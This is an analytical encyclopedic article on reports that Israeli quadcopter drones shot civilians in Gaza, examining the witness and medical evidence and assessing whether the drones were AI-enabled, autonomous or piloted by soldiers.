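# Allegations that AI-enabled Israeli quadcopter drones shot civilians in Gaza

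## What was reported in 2024, and how AI came into the story

Since the first weeks of the war in Gaza, which began on 7 October 2023, Palestinian residents, doctors and journalists have reported that small Israeli drones carrying guns shoot at civilians. People in Gaza call these drones quadcopters. The word strictly means a drone with four rotors, but they use it for any small multi-rotor drone, including those with six. Early in 2024, a news site and a human rights group published long accounts of the shootings. Some outlets that repeated these accounts added that the drones used artificial intelligence (AI), and a few writers described them as weapons that choose their own targets.

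The coverage often conflates whether quadcopters shot civilians with who or what decided to fire when they did. Evidence on the first question mostly leaves the second open. A wound, or a witness who saw the drone, can show that a bullet came from the air, but the person underneath cannot tell whether a soldier or a program gave the order.

### Who decides to fire

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian body that works to strengthen the law of armed conflict, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention (*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, 2025). Several states share this definition. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors detect heat, shape, movement or some other signal, and it strikes when the readings match a general "target profile", such as the radar signature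 of a type of military vehicle. The ICRC (2026) has since described such weapons as operating "without further human intervention" once activated.

Armed drones can have three levels of automation. At the lowest, the drone is remotely piloted, and a soldier flies it by its camera feed, picks out a person, aims and fires. At the middle level, the soldier still decides whether to shoot, but software does part of the work, such as steering the drone around walls, mapping a building or marking people in the picture. This level also includes fire-control systems, which aim a weapon or time its shot after a person has chosen the target. Only drones at the highest level, which select a target and fire on their own, are autonomous weapons.

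That last distinction does not depend on AI. Under the ICRC's definition, a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon, though it needs no computer. A drone that makes heavy use of machine learning may not meet the definition, because navigating autonomously or "locking on" to a target set beforehand is not enough by itself. "AI-enabled" means only that a machine uses machine learning or computer vision for some function, so the term is compatible with every case except the fully manual one. A report that a drone "has AI" therefore does not show who fired.

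The ICRC notes that an operator watches almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. A drone in Gaza could therefore have been autonomous even if a soldier was watching it on a screen; the test is whether it would have fired without that soldier's order. Some weapons also have an autonomous mode among several, so knowing a drone's model would not always show how it worked on a given day.

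### The first reports

The earliest press accounts described the drones as remote-controlled. Snopes, the fact-checking site, cites a November 2023 Telegraph report on "remote-controlled quadcopters equipped with rifles" around Gaza's hospitals. The Telegraph's source was Ghassan Abu Sitta, a British-Palestinian surgeon then working at al-Ahli hospital, who compared the machine to "a drone sniper".

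The news site Middle East Eye published the first long report, *War on Gaza* by the journalist Maha Hussaini, on 24 January 2024. Hussaini reported that the Israeli army was using remote-controlled quadcopters on a large scale for the first time in the Palestinian territories, against civilians and suspected fighters. Witnesses told the site that quadcopters opened fire on 11 January on a crowd waiting for aid trucks on al-Rasheed Street, near the Gaza City coast, and that more than 40 people died immediately. Others described shots fired at a taxi and a tent. The site asked the Israeli military for comment.

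Hussaini wrote that a quadcopter needs an operator within about 50 kilometres, usually a soldier in an armoured vehicle or a sniper hidden in a nearby building. This describes remote piloting, though the article gave no source for it.

According to the article, the exact models used on al-Rasheed Street were not known, but the Israeli military was known to use several. It gave the example of Lanius, a small loitering munition (a drone that waits over an area and destroys itself when it strikes) made by the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems. It also quoted three sentences about Lanius from Elbit's website, which continued to circulate long afterward.

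Less than four weeks later, Euro-Med Human Rights Monitor, a Geneva-based advocacy group, published *Gaza* (2024), a release dated 19 February. It listed shootings by date and place, many with named victims, and stated that quadcopters had killed "dozens of civilians". The group wrote that, "based on investigations", the army was using small drones "from the Matrice 600 and LANIUS categories", fitted with machine guns and missiles. The Matrice 600 is a six-rotor camera drone made by DJI.

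The release does not explain how the investigators identified either model. It mentions no wreckage, serial number or photograph of a Lanius, and none of the witnesses it quotes names a type of drone. The description that follows the two names, however, has a recognisable source. Here it is beside the Elbit text that Middle East Eye had printed in January:

| Elbit on Lanius, as Middle East Eye quoted it | Euro-Med on the drones in Gaza |
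|---|---|
| "highly manoeuvrable and versatile" | "highly mobile and versatile" |
| "designed for short-range operation" | "ideal for short-term operations" |
| "autonomously scout and map buildings and points of interest for possible threats" | "automatically search buildings and create maps" in order to find "possible targets" |
| "carry lethal or non-lethal payloads" | "carry lethal or non-lethal payloads" |
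| "mission profiles for special forces, military, law enforcement" | "missions for military personnel and special forces" |

The phrases come in the same order, and one is identical. The change from "short-range" to "short-term" looks like a paraphrasing error, perhaps introduced through Arabic, in which Euro-Med also published the release. The passage is almost certainly Elbit's sales copy, lightly reworded. It is therefore very weak evidence of what investigators found in Gaza, regardless of the value of the testimony around it.

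Euro-Med's rewording also changed the meaning in two ways. It replaced Elbit's "possible threats" with "possible targets", which comes closer to describing a machine that chooses whom to shoot. It also attributed abilities that Elbit had advertised for Lanius alone to "their systems", which included the Matrice 600, a camera drone.

Hussaini is connected to both the January article and the February release. Snopes describes her as a journalist and activist "of" Euro-Med, so the two should not count as independent sources on the drone models. The claim about the Lanius also became stronger between them. The January article said that the army was known to have the Lanius, but that the models used on al-Rasheed Street were unknown. By February, the release said it was one of two types that had killed people.

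The terms "artificial intelligence" and "AI" do not appear in the release. The closest reference is the sentence about automatic searching and mapping, which at face value describes a machine that assists. Elsewhere Euro-Med called the quadcopters "electronic-controlled" and wrote that they were easy to program and to operate remotely. Its central accusation, that the killings were deliberate, also depends on a person being in control and able to see the scene on a screen before firing. Euro-Med argued that the drones hovered long enough to observe an area closely and fired from short range, in public places where fighters are easy to tell from civilians.

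### How the drones became "AI-equipped"

AI entered the story within days, when the American news site Common Dreams retold the release in *Probe Documents Israeli Use of AI-Equipped 'Small Killer Drones' Against Civilians*. The article opened by citing the Euro-Med investigation for the claim that Israeli forces were deploying small drones "equipped with explosives, machine guns, and artificial intelligence". Its second paragraph repeated the two model names. The third cited the actual source of the AI claim, a promotional video in which Elbit describes its drones as "equipped with AI technologies" that let them navigate buildings and detect targets.

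Euro-Med named Lanius, Elbit advertised Lanius as having AI, and Common Dreams combined the two claims and credited the result to Euro-Med. Common Dreams disclosed the video, so anyone who read three paragraphs could see where the phrase came from. But someone who read only the headline would wrongly believe that human rights investigators had documented AI on the drones that were shooting people.

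The inference depends on Euro-Med's identification of the model as Lanius, for which the release offers no evidence. If that identification is right and Elbit's advertising is accurate, then some Israeli drones in Gaza were AI-enabled, and it would be odd to leave that out. But Lanius kills by blowing itself up, and the witnesses were mostly describing bullets. Even if Lanius drones did carry out the shootings, mapping a building and detecting a person in it would put the drone at the middle level of control, and would not explain how the decision to fire was made.

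A day after the release came out, TRT World's *Israel systematically uses quadcopter drones to kill Palestinians* (2024) covered the same findings, including the same brothers shot in a tent in Rafah and the same aid queue, without naming any drone models or adding any mention of AI. Without the name Lanius, a reporter had nothing to lead them to Elbit's video.

However, AFP's *Israel deploys new military AI in Gaza war* (2024) had already reported on 10 February, nine days before the release, that the army was using some AI-enabled technology in combat for the first time, and that this was raising fears about autonomous weapons. A senior defence official told the agency that the technology was destroying enemy drones and mapping Hamas's tunnels. An editor who had read that story would hardly have found "AI-equipped" drones surprising.

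Later writers tend to link AI to the quadcopters in one of two ways, and neither adds a new observation of a drone.

The name Lanius partly explains how AI came into the story. In a September 2026 article for the American site Truthout, Hijazi and Nassar (2026) credited Euro-Med with the finding that Israel deploys two armed models and described one of them, Lanius, as "a purpose-built AI-powered military drone". Common Dreams had introduced AI in a similar way two and a half years earlier, but Truthout put "AI-powered" in the same sentence that cites Euro-Med.

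Other accounts link the drones to AI by discussing them alongside Israel's targeting support systems, software that proposes or ranks people or places to attack but does not carry out the attack. Arab News' *How Israel's use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare* (2025) opens with kill lists, facial recognition cameras and "quadcopter drones mounted with machine guns", and its next sentence refers to the military's AI-powered systems. The E-International Relations essay *Droned Lives, from Gaza to the World* recounts Euro-Med's findings under the heading "Algorithms of Death", but its text distinguishes two roles for drones, collecting data for target-making algorithms and replacing soldiers on the ground, and places the armed quadcopters in the second. Megivern goes furthest in *How Can the International Community Protect Gazan Civilians From Killer Robots*, treating the sniper drones as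 an example of lethal autonomous weapons.

In April 2024, Zeteo published *Israel's Armed Quadcopters in Gaza Mark a Dangerous New Era* by the national security reporter Spencer Ackerman. The article also covered Lavender, an Israeli system that sifts surveillance data to predict who is a militant, but treated it as a separate development from the quadcopters. Ackerman repeated Euro-Med's two model names but added that the exact make and model of the drones over Gaza were unknown. He described Lanius as flying autonomously until an operator commands it to detonate. When he asked the Israeli military about armed quadcopters, a spokesperson replied, "We do not comment on operational tools."

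### The recordings of crying babies

Ackerman's article began with what was by then the best-known story about the drones. On 16 April 2024, Hussaini reported in Middle East Eye's *Israeli drones lure Palestinians with crying children recordings then shoot them* that quadcopters had played recordings of crying infants and screaming women in the Nuseirat refugee camp on the two previous nights, then fired on people who came out to help. Eyewitnesses said seven to ten people were injured. Hussaini's article again called the quadcopters "remote-controlled drones" and did not mention AI.

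It quoted two residents by name. Samira Abu al-Leil, 49, heard a woman's voice calling for help and said that men who ran out were shot. Muhammed Abu Youssef, 19, heard babies crying at about two in the morning but stayed indoors because he had already seen warnings on social media that the sounds were recordings.

Al Jazeera followed on 20 April with an interview with a witness from Nuseirat. Snopes found the testimony nearly identical to what Middle East Eye had published and could not tell whether both accounts came from the same person. Al Jazeera also spoke to Hussaini, who said that Euro-Med had heard of the "bizarre sounds" in mid-April and that she had gone to Nuseirat in person. NDTV's *Israeli Drones Use Sounds Of Crying Babies To Lure Palestinians* (2024) was still repeating her account in December. It named Abu Anas al-Shahrour as a man who went out to help and was shot in the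 head. The New Arab's *Israeli army broadcasts baby cries and women screaming to 'lure and kill'* (2024) credited the finding to Euro-Med. One investigator's visit lay behind much of what Middle East Eye, Al Jazeera and Euro-Med published, so a reader could easily have mistaken their reports for separate confirmations.

Snopes concluded that it could neither confirm the events nor rule them out. The earliest posts it found came from two X accounts, both at 11:49 p.m. Gaza time on 14 April, and it found only one video offered as proof. Hussaini told Snopes that she had interviewed at least five people and that many more had talked to her but were too afraid to be recorded. Snopes also noted that the story of a crying infant used as bait is an old urban legend and common in war propaganda. The Israeli military had made a nearly identical accusation against Hamas in December 2023, which was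 also unverified.

Snopes rejected outright one argument made by some sceptics, that the army could not have quadcopters able to carry guns or grenades on night attacks. It called this reasoning "demonstrably flawed", citing the Telegraph's report and Elbit's marketing of a weapon mount for such drones.

Accounts from a different camp, Bureij, appeared later in 2024. In Al Majalla's *Sounds of screams and barks*, a witness described crying children and women's pleas in the alleys, then quadcopters that dropped small bombs or fired on the young men who went to look. These accounts from another outlet and another place add some support, but less than they would have in April, because by the time they appeared the Nuseirat video had been viewed more than a million times and people in Gaza had been warning one another about the recordings for months.

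## Whether quadcopters shot civilians

The accusation contains three claims: Israeli drones fired guns in Gaza, the shots hit civilians, and whoever controlled the fire meant to hit civilians. A relative who saw a drone kill someone can describe the shooting and identify the victim, but knows much less about what the operator saw or intended. Showing intent therefore requires other evidence, such as soldiers' accounts, orders and footage.

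### What families and doctors describe

Many of the cases that Euro-Med Human Rights Monitor published in February 2024 include a victim's name, a date and a place. Osama Abu Jama told the group that he left his tent in Rafah's al-Shaboura camp on 12 February after hearing gunfire. Less than a minute later, he said, a quadcopter began shooting "right at our tent", wounding him and killing his sons Muhib, 19, and Elyas, 17, who had mental and physical disabilities. In Khan Younis, another father said that a quadcopter shot his 13-year-old son, Amir Odeh, through a window on the eighth floor of the Palestinian Red Crescent headquarters, where he was playing with his cousins. A soldier in the street would have struggled to make that shot, but a sniper in another tall building might have been able to.

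In Euro-Med Human Rights Monitor's *Israeli army expands its use of quadcopters to kill more Palestinian civilians* (2024), Nidal Odeh describes the death of his sister Silah, 52, on 21 May. She was leading about twelve people out of Jabalia camp with a white flag when, he said, a quadcopter shot her in the head. Artillery shells followed. Two or three hours later, a small aircraft flew into the house where the family was sheltering and photographed them, and then soldiers came in. Because soldiers were nearby, an Israeli drone is more plausible, but a sniper on the ground is also possible.

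*Eyewitnesses in Gaza say Israel is using sniper drones to shoot Palestinians*, a November 2024 report by the American public broadcaster NPR, draws on its own interviews with more than a dozen people over five months. Adeeb Shaqfa, 55, said he was walking in Rafah with his son Saher on a quiet afternoon, 31 May, when a drone appeared and shot Saher. He said it then shot two men who ran to help, one of whom died, and that two older women nearby were also killed. In a voice message from Jabalia, four quick shots interrupt Fatma Daama, who remarks casually, "That's the quadcopter." Another witness described a noise like fans coming closer, followed by gunfire.

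Several doctors said they heard from patients or their families that quadcopters had shot civilians. Nizam Mamode, a British surgeon who volunteered at Nasser Hospital in Khan Younis in August and September 2024, told a committee of the UK Parliament that drones "would come down and pick off civilians, children". He said he heard such accounts day after day, including from children who said a quadcopter had hovered over them and shot them as they lay on the ground after a bombing. Mimi Syed, an American emergency physician who worked at Nasser that summer, told NPR that she always asked families what had happened, and that every time they said it was a quadcopter.

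Mamode and Syed were at the same hospital in overlapping months, so their patients partly overlapped. But Ghassan Abu Sitta told NPR of more than 20 gunshot injuries from drones in one day at al-Ahli in November 2023, and Nabeel Rana, an American vascular surgeon, reported quadcopter attacks on children after working at al-Aqsa Hospital in mid-2024. These accounts come from different hospitals and stages of the war, and not all of them passed through Euro-Med. A shared rumour could explain some of them, but it is a poor explanation for all of them, especially where people describe watching the drone fire.

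The evidence for individual cases is weaker. Drones are overhead so often in Gaza that people who didn't see what shot them may well blame a drone they could hear. Surgeons can confirm the wound but usually have to rely on the patient's account of what fired the shot.

### The Costs of War study

The most detailed attempt to overcome this problem is *Lethal Precision Without Accountability* (Syed, Bryant and colleagues, June 2026), from Costs of War, a research project at Brown University. It combines Syed's patient records with a ballistic analysis by Wes Bryant, a former US Air Force targeting specialist who also led civilian harm assessments at the Pentagon. Their co-authors were Charles Blaha, a former State Department official, and the anthropologist Catherine Lutz.

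Syed documented 18 children with gunshot wounds in August and September 2024, mostly single small-calibre shots to the head, neck, chest or abdomen. The people who brought the children in blamed a quadcopter in 90% of the cases, or about 16. The paper examines five cases closely, all from August.

| Child | What witnesses reported | Injury and outcome | Estimated entry angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira al-Dariny, girl, 4 | Quadcopters firing around the tents; her parents found her on the ground | Bullet lodged in the brain; survived surgery | 30–60° |
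| Girl, 14 | A quadcopter outside the family's tent in al-Mawasi | Bullet lodged in the spinal cord; survived with severe neurological damage | 30–60° |
| Boy, 7 | A quadcopter shot him as he played in a humanitarian zone; nobody else nearby was hit | Bullet left in the neck; survived | 30–60° |
| Girl, 14 | A quadcopter shot her on a road in Khan Younis | Neck wound; dead on arrival | None given |
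| Boy, 3 | Quadcopters in the area during an evacuation | Head wound, then run over by a car; dead on arrival | None given |

Some relatives said that a quadcopter shot the child, while others said only that one was nearby. Mira's parents found her after the shot.

The study's main new evidence is the angle at which the bullets struck. It compared each entry wound with the bullet's final position and orientation, and concluded that the shots came from well above. It argues that gunfire from the ground usually arrives at well under 30 degrees, especially in terrain as flat as Gaza's.

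Geometry supports the general point. The tangent of the downward angle is the shooter's height divided by the horizontal distance to the target. A drone hovering at 30 metres would fire at an angle between 30 and 60 degrees if the target were roughly 17 to 52 metres away. For a sniper on a 15-metre roof, the target would have to be within 26 metres for the angle to reach 30 degrees, and at 100 metres the angle would be less than 9 degrees.

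But a scan shows the bullet's path relative to the body, which may not have been upright. If a child bends 30 degrees towards that rooftop sniper 100 metres away, the bullet enters at nearly 40 degrees, well inside the study's range. Children who are playing or ducking from gunfire are often bent over, and the authors do not explain how they established anyone's posture. A bullet can also change course inside the body, and the authors note that the one in the seven-year-old's neck tumbled.

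All three bullets stayed in the body. Syed and colleagues say that tissue can stop a jacketed rifle bullet, and that this is likelier when the shot comes from near or beyond the weapon's effective range. A shot from that far away fits poorly with a drone hovering close by. A stray bullet that has travelled several kilometres comes down slowly and steeply, so it could look similar on a scan. Syed and colleagues consider stray bullets improbable given the number and precision of the wounds, but they base this on professional experience and offer no comparison with other shootings.

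The 18 cases are not a random sample either. Syed saw dozens more such casualties and fully documented only those she had time for. The paper at one point describes the 18 as wounds "suspected to be inflicted by tactical drones". If suspicion of a drone helped decide which cases she recorded, the 90% figure is weak evidence of how often drones caused gunshot wounds overall. The paper also cites a New York Times survey in which 44 of 65 American health workers reported seeing multiple children shot in the head or chest. The survey shows that such wounds were common, but not what fired the bullets.

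Perhaps the study's most persuasive evidence comes from a mass evacuation of al-Mawasi in August 2024, when, according to the study, Israel had no ground troops there. On some days, at least seven children with single gunshot wounds to the head arrived within a few hours. If there were no troops, a nearby sniper is ruled out and a drone is the better explanation. The scans would not be enough on their own, but together with the witness accounts and this setting, they make it likely that drones shot at least some of these children.

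### Bullets, pellets and fragments

Accounts conflict about what the drones fired. Syed and colleagues identify the projectiles in their five cases as jacketed 5.56×45 mm and 7.62×51 mm NATO rifle rounds, which Israeli forces use. They contrast these with the 7.62×39 mm rounds in Hamas's arsenal. Mamode described small pellets. Euro-Med, citing Gaza's health ministry, wrote in February 2024 that many victims had unusually shaped wounds because the bullets came from quadcopters and not from "rifle-type weapons". But in the same release it described machine guns mounted under the drones, and machine guns commonly fire rifle cartridges.

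The identification of the bullets as NATO rounds is uncertain. Syed and colleagues do not report that anyone removed and measured a bullet. The bullets in the two neck cases stayed in place, and they report no scan for the children who died. The NATO and Hamas 7.62 mm bullets differ in diameter by only about a tenth of a millimetre, so they would be hard to tell apart by their width on a scan. The study's wound sketches are AI-generated versions of Syed's photographs, so they cannot help verify such details. Even a certain match to NATO ammunition would point to an Israeli gun but would not show that a drone carried it, because soldiers on the ground use the same ammunition.

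Both descriptions could be right if several kinds of drone were in use. Quadcopters in Gaza also drop small bombs that can spray metal fragments, and a person hit by these might reasonably say that a drone had "shot" them. Osama Abu Jama said that doctors left shrapnel in his wound, although he described gunfire. Descriptions of the drones' size also vary. In Hijazi and Nassar's article, a man whose friend died of a bullet wound at a burial in June 2025 saw a drone about the size of a floor tile. The New Arab's *How Israel's quadcopters traumatise, maim and kill Palestinians in Gaza* (2024) describes a drone 1.6 metres wide and weighing about ten kilograms, on which a rifle would fit far more easily.

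One reason to treat Euro-Med's first reports of "quadcopter" shootings as provisional is that it changed the weapon in its account of Jihad al-Dardasawi's death. It first reported, in a version carried in Jordan News' *The IOF has escalated premeditated murder against Gazans*, that a quadcopter shot al-Dardasawi, 49, on 4 February 2024. In its 19 February release, it wrote that a drone had killed him with a small missile on 3 February, and gave his age as 50. The later version has better support, including an eyewitness, a video clip and shrapnel marks on a wall, but Euro-Med did not mention that it had changed the weapon.

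### The shooting on al-Rasheed Street

The deadliest incident on Euro-Med's list is the shooting of people waiting for flour on al-Rasheed Street on 11 January 2024. Euro-Med counted 50 dead and dozens injured, somewhat more than Middle East Eye's witnesses did. Both accounts name quadcopters, but they are not independent because Maha Hussaini is linked to both.

According to Euro-Med Human Rights Monitor, the drones arrived suddenly and opened fire, and survivors fled with the wounded, leaving the dead in the road. The group mentions no other weapon. It also gives no victims' names, hospital records or number of drones for that day, though it names victims of much smaller incidents. The reported 50 deaths and dozens of injuries are hard to reconcile with its description of the crowd as "dozens of residents" unless the fire hit nearly everyone there. A small drone can carry only limited ammunition,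 so a toll that high would require several drones or another weapon as well.

Euro-Med says at least six similar shootings followed in the same area, which it places near the Kuwait roundabout on Salah al-Din Road. That road runs inland, while al-Rasheed Street follows the coast. A better-known killing happened on al-Rasheed Street on 29 February, when more than 100 people died around an aid convoy. Accounts of that day mainly describe fire from troops and tanks and a crush around the trucks, and they are not evidence about 11 January.

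The testimony is good reason to believe that drones fired on people waiting for food that day, but it remains unproven that drones alone killed 50 people.

### How many people quadcopters killed

The often-repeated figure of about 1,000 deaths comes from Gaza's health ministry, not from Euro-Med. In August 2024, The New Arab quoted it from a ministry press statement, which counted 350 women and 150 children among the dead. The article gives no method for the count. In October, TRT World's *Quadcopter strikes* (2024) used the number in its headline as a total for "one year", but its text repeats the ministry's earlier figure.

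Euro-Med's own claims were much lower. In both February and June 2024, it wrote that the drones had killed "dozens" of civilians. In February it also wrote that snipers and quadcopters together had killed or wounded "hundreds", but in June it wrote "dozens" in an otherwise nearly identical sentence. A cumulative total cannot fall, so at least one of these descriptions is wrong or very imprecise.

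A reliable count would require telling drone bullets from sniper bullets, and quadcopter bombs from other explosives, but hospitals often lacked working scanners. Syed and colleagues conclude that the exact number of children shot, including by drones, is impossible to know. The ministry's figure of 1,000 may be too high or too low, and it appears to be an estimate because the ministry's numbers are round.

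### The Israeli army's answer

The Israeli military denies targeting civilians. It told NPR that the allegation of indiscriminate fire at children and other uninvolved civilians was "completely baseless". It said it was unaware of the Rafah shooting that Shaqfa described and that such conduct did not align "in any way with IDF directives and protocols". Danny Danon, Israel's ambassador to the United Nations, would not answer specific questions about sniper drones but said Israel used sophisticated weapons to minimise civilian casualties. Defence officials in Ynetnews' *IDF*, discussing air strikes more generally, said the army had rejected hundreds of targets and that its targeting was "moral and precise".

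A defender of the army could add that Hamas fights in crowded districts, that many guns were firing, and that frightened witnesses cannot tell where a bullet came from. The army said Hamas fighters were hiding in Nasser Hospital in early February 2024, around the time a surgeon there says a drone shot a nurse on a balcony. Even Syed and colleagues think small armed drones should reduce civilian casualties, because the operator can look closely before firing. On this argument, some victims were fighters, some were mistaken for fighters, and others were hit by something else.

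Mistaken identity may explain some shootings of adults, but it poorly explains an aimed shot at a four-year-old. In that case, the army's better defence is that its drone did not fire or was aiming at someone else. The army's being "unaware" of an incident does not rebut the allegation. NPR supplied dates and places for specific shootings, and the army is far better able than any witness to check which drones were flying there.

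No official quoted in these reports has confirmed that drones fired guns in Gaza. The army did not answer when NPR repeatedly asked about it. The New Arab reported that army spokesman Daniel Hagari called the quadcopter an effective weapon, but its account of his remarks does not mention guns. Hijazi and Nassar report that security officials told Israel's Channel 14 about "a new generation of lethal weapons" and likened operating a quadcopter to watching a video game. All of these remarks could equally refer to the grenade-dropping drones that soldiers have described.

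The evidence that the army had gun-armed drones is better. NPR described a defence ministry video, from around 2018, of soldiers using one at a shooting range. Anthony Aguilar, a retired US Special Forces officer who guarded aid sites in Gaza for a contractor in 2025, told Syed and colleagues that he regularly saw Israeli drones over crowds there, fitted as needed with rifles, bomblets, loudspeakers or pepper spray. His testimony is valuable because it does not depend on patients' accounts. His sightings and the testimony of people who watched drones shoot make it very likely that gun-armed quadcopters fired in Gaza, though this has not been officially confirmed.

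Israel has barred foreign journalists from independent access to Gaza and, according to Syed and colleagues, independent investigators too, which makes these claims much harder to test. Outsiders cannot freely examine a shooting site, collect bullets or interview neighbours separately before their accounts converge. Reporters therefore rely on voice messages, visiting doctors and local journalists, some of whom also work for advocacy groups. The ban hinders the checking of both true and false accusations, so the lack of independent forensic proof is not good evidence that the shootings did not happen.

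### What soldiers' accounts add on intent

In September 2026 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published Yaniv Kubovich's interview with a drone operator identified by the pseudonym "Nir". Slobodna Bosna's *IZRAELSKI OFICIR PROGOVORIO O GAZI* (2026) describes him as an air force reserve major who commanded a strike cell attached to ground brigades. Nir said that when he asked an intelligence officer for targets, the officer replied, "You have two million targets in Gaza." He took this to mean that the army could treat almost anyone there as a target. Anadolu Ajansı's *Eski İsrail askeri "Gazze’de İsrail ordusunun kimi isterse hedef alabildiğini" itiraf etti* also reports his claim that soldiers invented suspicions about people after killing them. He described an attack on ambulances as well, but the fire came from the ground.

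Neither article names the aircraft he flew, but his role suggests something larger than a quadcopter. Another Israeli drone operator told Newsweek that the drones over Gaza were mostly Hermes models, large fixed-wing aircraft flown from command rooms. Israel Defense's *I Offed Two Hamas Terrorists and Saved One of Our Teams* describes air force Hermes 900 crews talking to troops in Gaza from far away. Infantry and special forces units fly the small drones, according to Syed and colleagues. Nir's testimony is therefore evidence about the army's attitude to civilians, but probably not about quadcopter shootings.

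The German magazine Der Spiegel published interviews with ten Israelis the following month. It reached some of them with help from Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony. Mladina's *»Navodilo je bilo* (2026) reports that nearly all spoke anonymously and that Der Spiegel checked their statements as far as it could and judged them credible.

*İsrail askerlerinden "Gazze'de sivillerin hedef alındığı ve evlerin sistematik yıkıldığı" itirafları* (Karadağ, 2026) reports accounts from Israeli soldiers. Itay, a soldier in northern Gaza, said the rule in his sector in the first weeks was to shoot everyone they saw. David, an infantryman, said his commander forbade shooting women and children but wanted men of military age killed, and that his unit shot many who were unarmed. Yair, a drone pilot, described strike categories that allowed for zero, five, ten or up to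 twenty civilian deaths. He was most likely talking about aircraft with missiles or bombs, since a drone firing single bullets would not need an allowance of twenty. Yaakov, a reservist, said a drone strike killed three people because soldiers took their walking together for a military formation. He did not specify the type of drone in that account.

These men describe soldiers deliberately killing people whom they had little or no reason to think were fighters. Their accounts make deliberate quadcopter shootings more plausible, but do not show what the operator believed in any given case. An operator may aim at an unarmed man because he has crossed an invisible line or is of military age, and still call him a terrorist. David's commander drew a distinction that Itay's unit apparently did not, which is also a reason not to assume that the whole army was following a single order.

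In Shaqfa's account, a quadcopter shot one man and then the people who came to help him, a pattern that is hard to explain by stray bullets. Hijazi and Nassar report that in May 2026 a soldier from Israel's Kfir Brigade posted a video of a quadcopter firing on two barefoot children, who appeared to survive. They also cite a UN commission of inquiry, which found that a drone strike by the same brigade killed two brothers aged 9 and 10. The boys were collecting firewood, and the nearest soldiers were over 300 metres away. The finding does not establish that the drone carried a gun, but at that distance it is hard to argue that the boys were an immediate threat to troops.

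## Whether the drones were piloted by soldiers or used AI

The evidence on who or what decided to fire comes mainly from manufacturers, soldiers and leaked documents. The three competing accounts are that the drones selected targets themselves, that soldiers piloted them and fired, and that soldiers fired while a computer helped them aim or track.

### Drones that select their own targets

The argument that the drones were autonomous usually relies on Lanius, a drone made by Elbit Systems, and the company's own material gives it some support. *LANIUS*, a 2022 Elbit brochure, describes a racing quadcopter whose onboard computer lets it take off, navigate and scout without a user. The drone uses video to find a way into a building, maps the inside while tracking its own position, and classifies the people it detects as combatants or non-combatants. It can also lie in wait for a target, which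 the trade site IEN calls "ambush mode".

Elbit says a person must approve an attack. According to the brochure, "attack missions require man-in-the-loop control to approve fire procedures", and the company's promotional video shows an operator watching live footage and setting off the explosion from a handheld device. An earlier edition of Elbit Systems' *LANIUS* said approval was required for "human attack missions", which left unclear whether the rule covered attacks on objects, such as a blocked door. The company's current page, Elbit Systems' *LANIUS-X*, says any attack requires approval and describes a drone that a soldier flies with a tablet and goggles.

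Someone who believes the drones chose their own targets can reply that Elbit or the army could remove the requirement for human approval. Software that can detect a person, label them a combatant and fly to them needs only one more step to attack alone. Radio links often fail inside buildings, which gives an army a reason to want that step. Helfrich (2022), in *These Israeli Urban Battlefield Assassin Drones Are Nightmare Fuel*, noted that Elbit had not explained whether Lanius could continue a mission after losing contact with its operator. Approval can also become a formality if the operator has only seconds to decide and trusts the software's label.

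Yaron Sarig, who heads the AI and autonomy programme at Israel's Ministry of Defense, says in the ministry's *This is the First Robotics War* (2025) that Israel deployed "tens of thousands of autonomous systems", including drone swarms. The ministry also announced in *Israel MOD Purchases Advanced Drones and Autonomous Systems from Elbit Systems* that it had ordered Elbit drones that can work in "Seek & Strike" swarms. According to the defence publication Janes, the order probably includes small drones that use Legion-X, the control system that Lanius is part of.

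These statements make it likely that the army used AI-enabled drones somewhere in the war, but neither says that a drone picked out a person and attacked without an order. Defence companies and officials often call a machine autonomous because it can fly itself, but the Red Cross definition requires more than that.

The size of Lanius is a bigger problem for this account. The table uses manufacturers' figures to compare it with two Israeli systems that do carry guns.

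| | Lanius | SMASH Dragon | Bird of Prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Elbit | Smart Shooter | Elbit, with Duke Robotics |
| Weapon | Explosive charge | Rifle or 40 mm grenade launcher | Rifle or 40 mm grenade launcher |
| Weight | 1.25 kg at take-off, including a 150 g payload | 7 kg for the gun, ammunition and mount, without the drone | Under 23 kg in total |
| Flight time | 7 minutes | Not stated | Over 45 minutes |

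Lanius can carry 150 grams, which is about the weight of a dozen 5.56 mm cartridges and leaves no allowance for a gun. The armed payload of SMASH Dragon weighs more than five times as much as an entire Lanius. Recoil would be a problem even if the gun weighed nothing. A 5.56 mm bullet weighs about 4 grams and leaves the barrel at roughly 900 metres per second, so each shot would push the 1.25 kg Lanius backwards at nearly 3 metres per second, compared with about 0.16 metres per second for a 23 kg drone.

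Syed and colleagues repeat Euro-Med's claim that Lanius can carry small arms, but judging by Elbit's figures, it almost certainly can't. The newer LANIUS-X may be able to lift more. Elbit gives no payload weight for it, but still describes it as a munition and mentions no gun. The company calls LANIUS-X "combat-proven" without saying where it was used.

The reports of shooting and the claims about autonomy are therefore mostly about different drones. Lanius may have killed people in Gaza by exploding near them, but it almost certainly did not fire the bullets that doctors found.

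### Soldiers piloting and firing

Bird of Prey fits witnesses' descriptions much better. It grew out of TIKAD, a gun drone from Duke Robotics, which veterans of Israeli special forces founded in 2014. NPR reports that Duke and Elbit partnered in 2021 to develop and sell it.

According to Elbit Systems' *Bird of Prey*, the gun sits on a motorised mount that turns on two axes and corrects for the drone's movements. A separately stabilised sight with daylight and thermal cameras shows the gunner the target. The gunner can steer the drone by hand or free up attention for aiming by letting it follow a planned route. A computer calculates the ballistics for whichever weapon the drone is carrying, and the gunner operates the weapon from a ground control station. Elbit says the system folds into a backpack and that one soldier can carry, launch and use it.

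Syed and colleagues similarly write that a single soldier, or a team of two or three, launches small armed drones in Gaza from a rooftop or a secured position and identifies targets on video. The drones' usual range is one to five kilometres, far less than the 50 kilometres Middle East Eye gave. The controller normally needs a clear line of sight to the drone, so operators rarely work from rear command centres, where senior officers could supervise them.

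Syed and colleagues think human control makes the accusation more serious. They blame the way the army uses the drones, rather than the technology, because the operator can look closely before firing.

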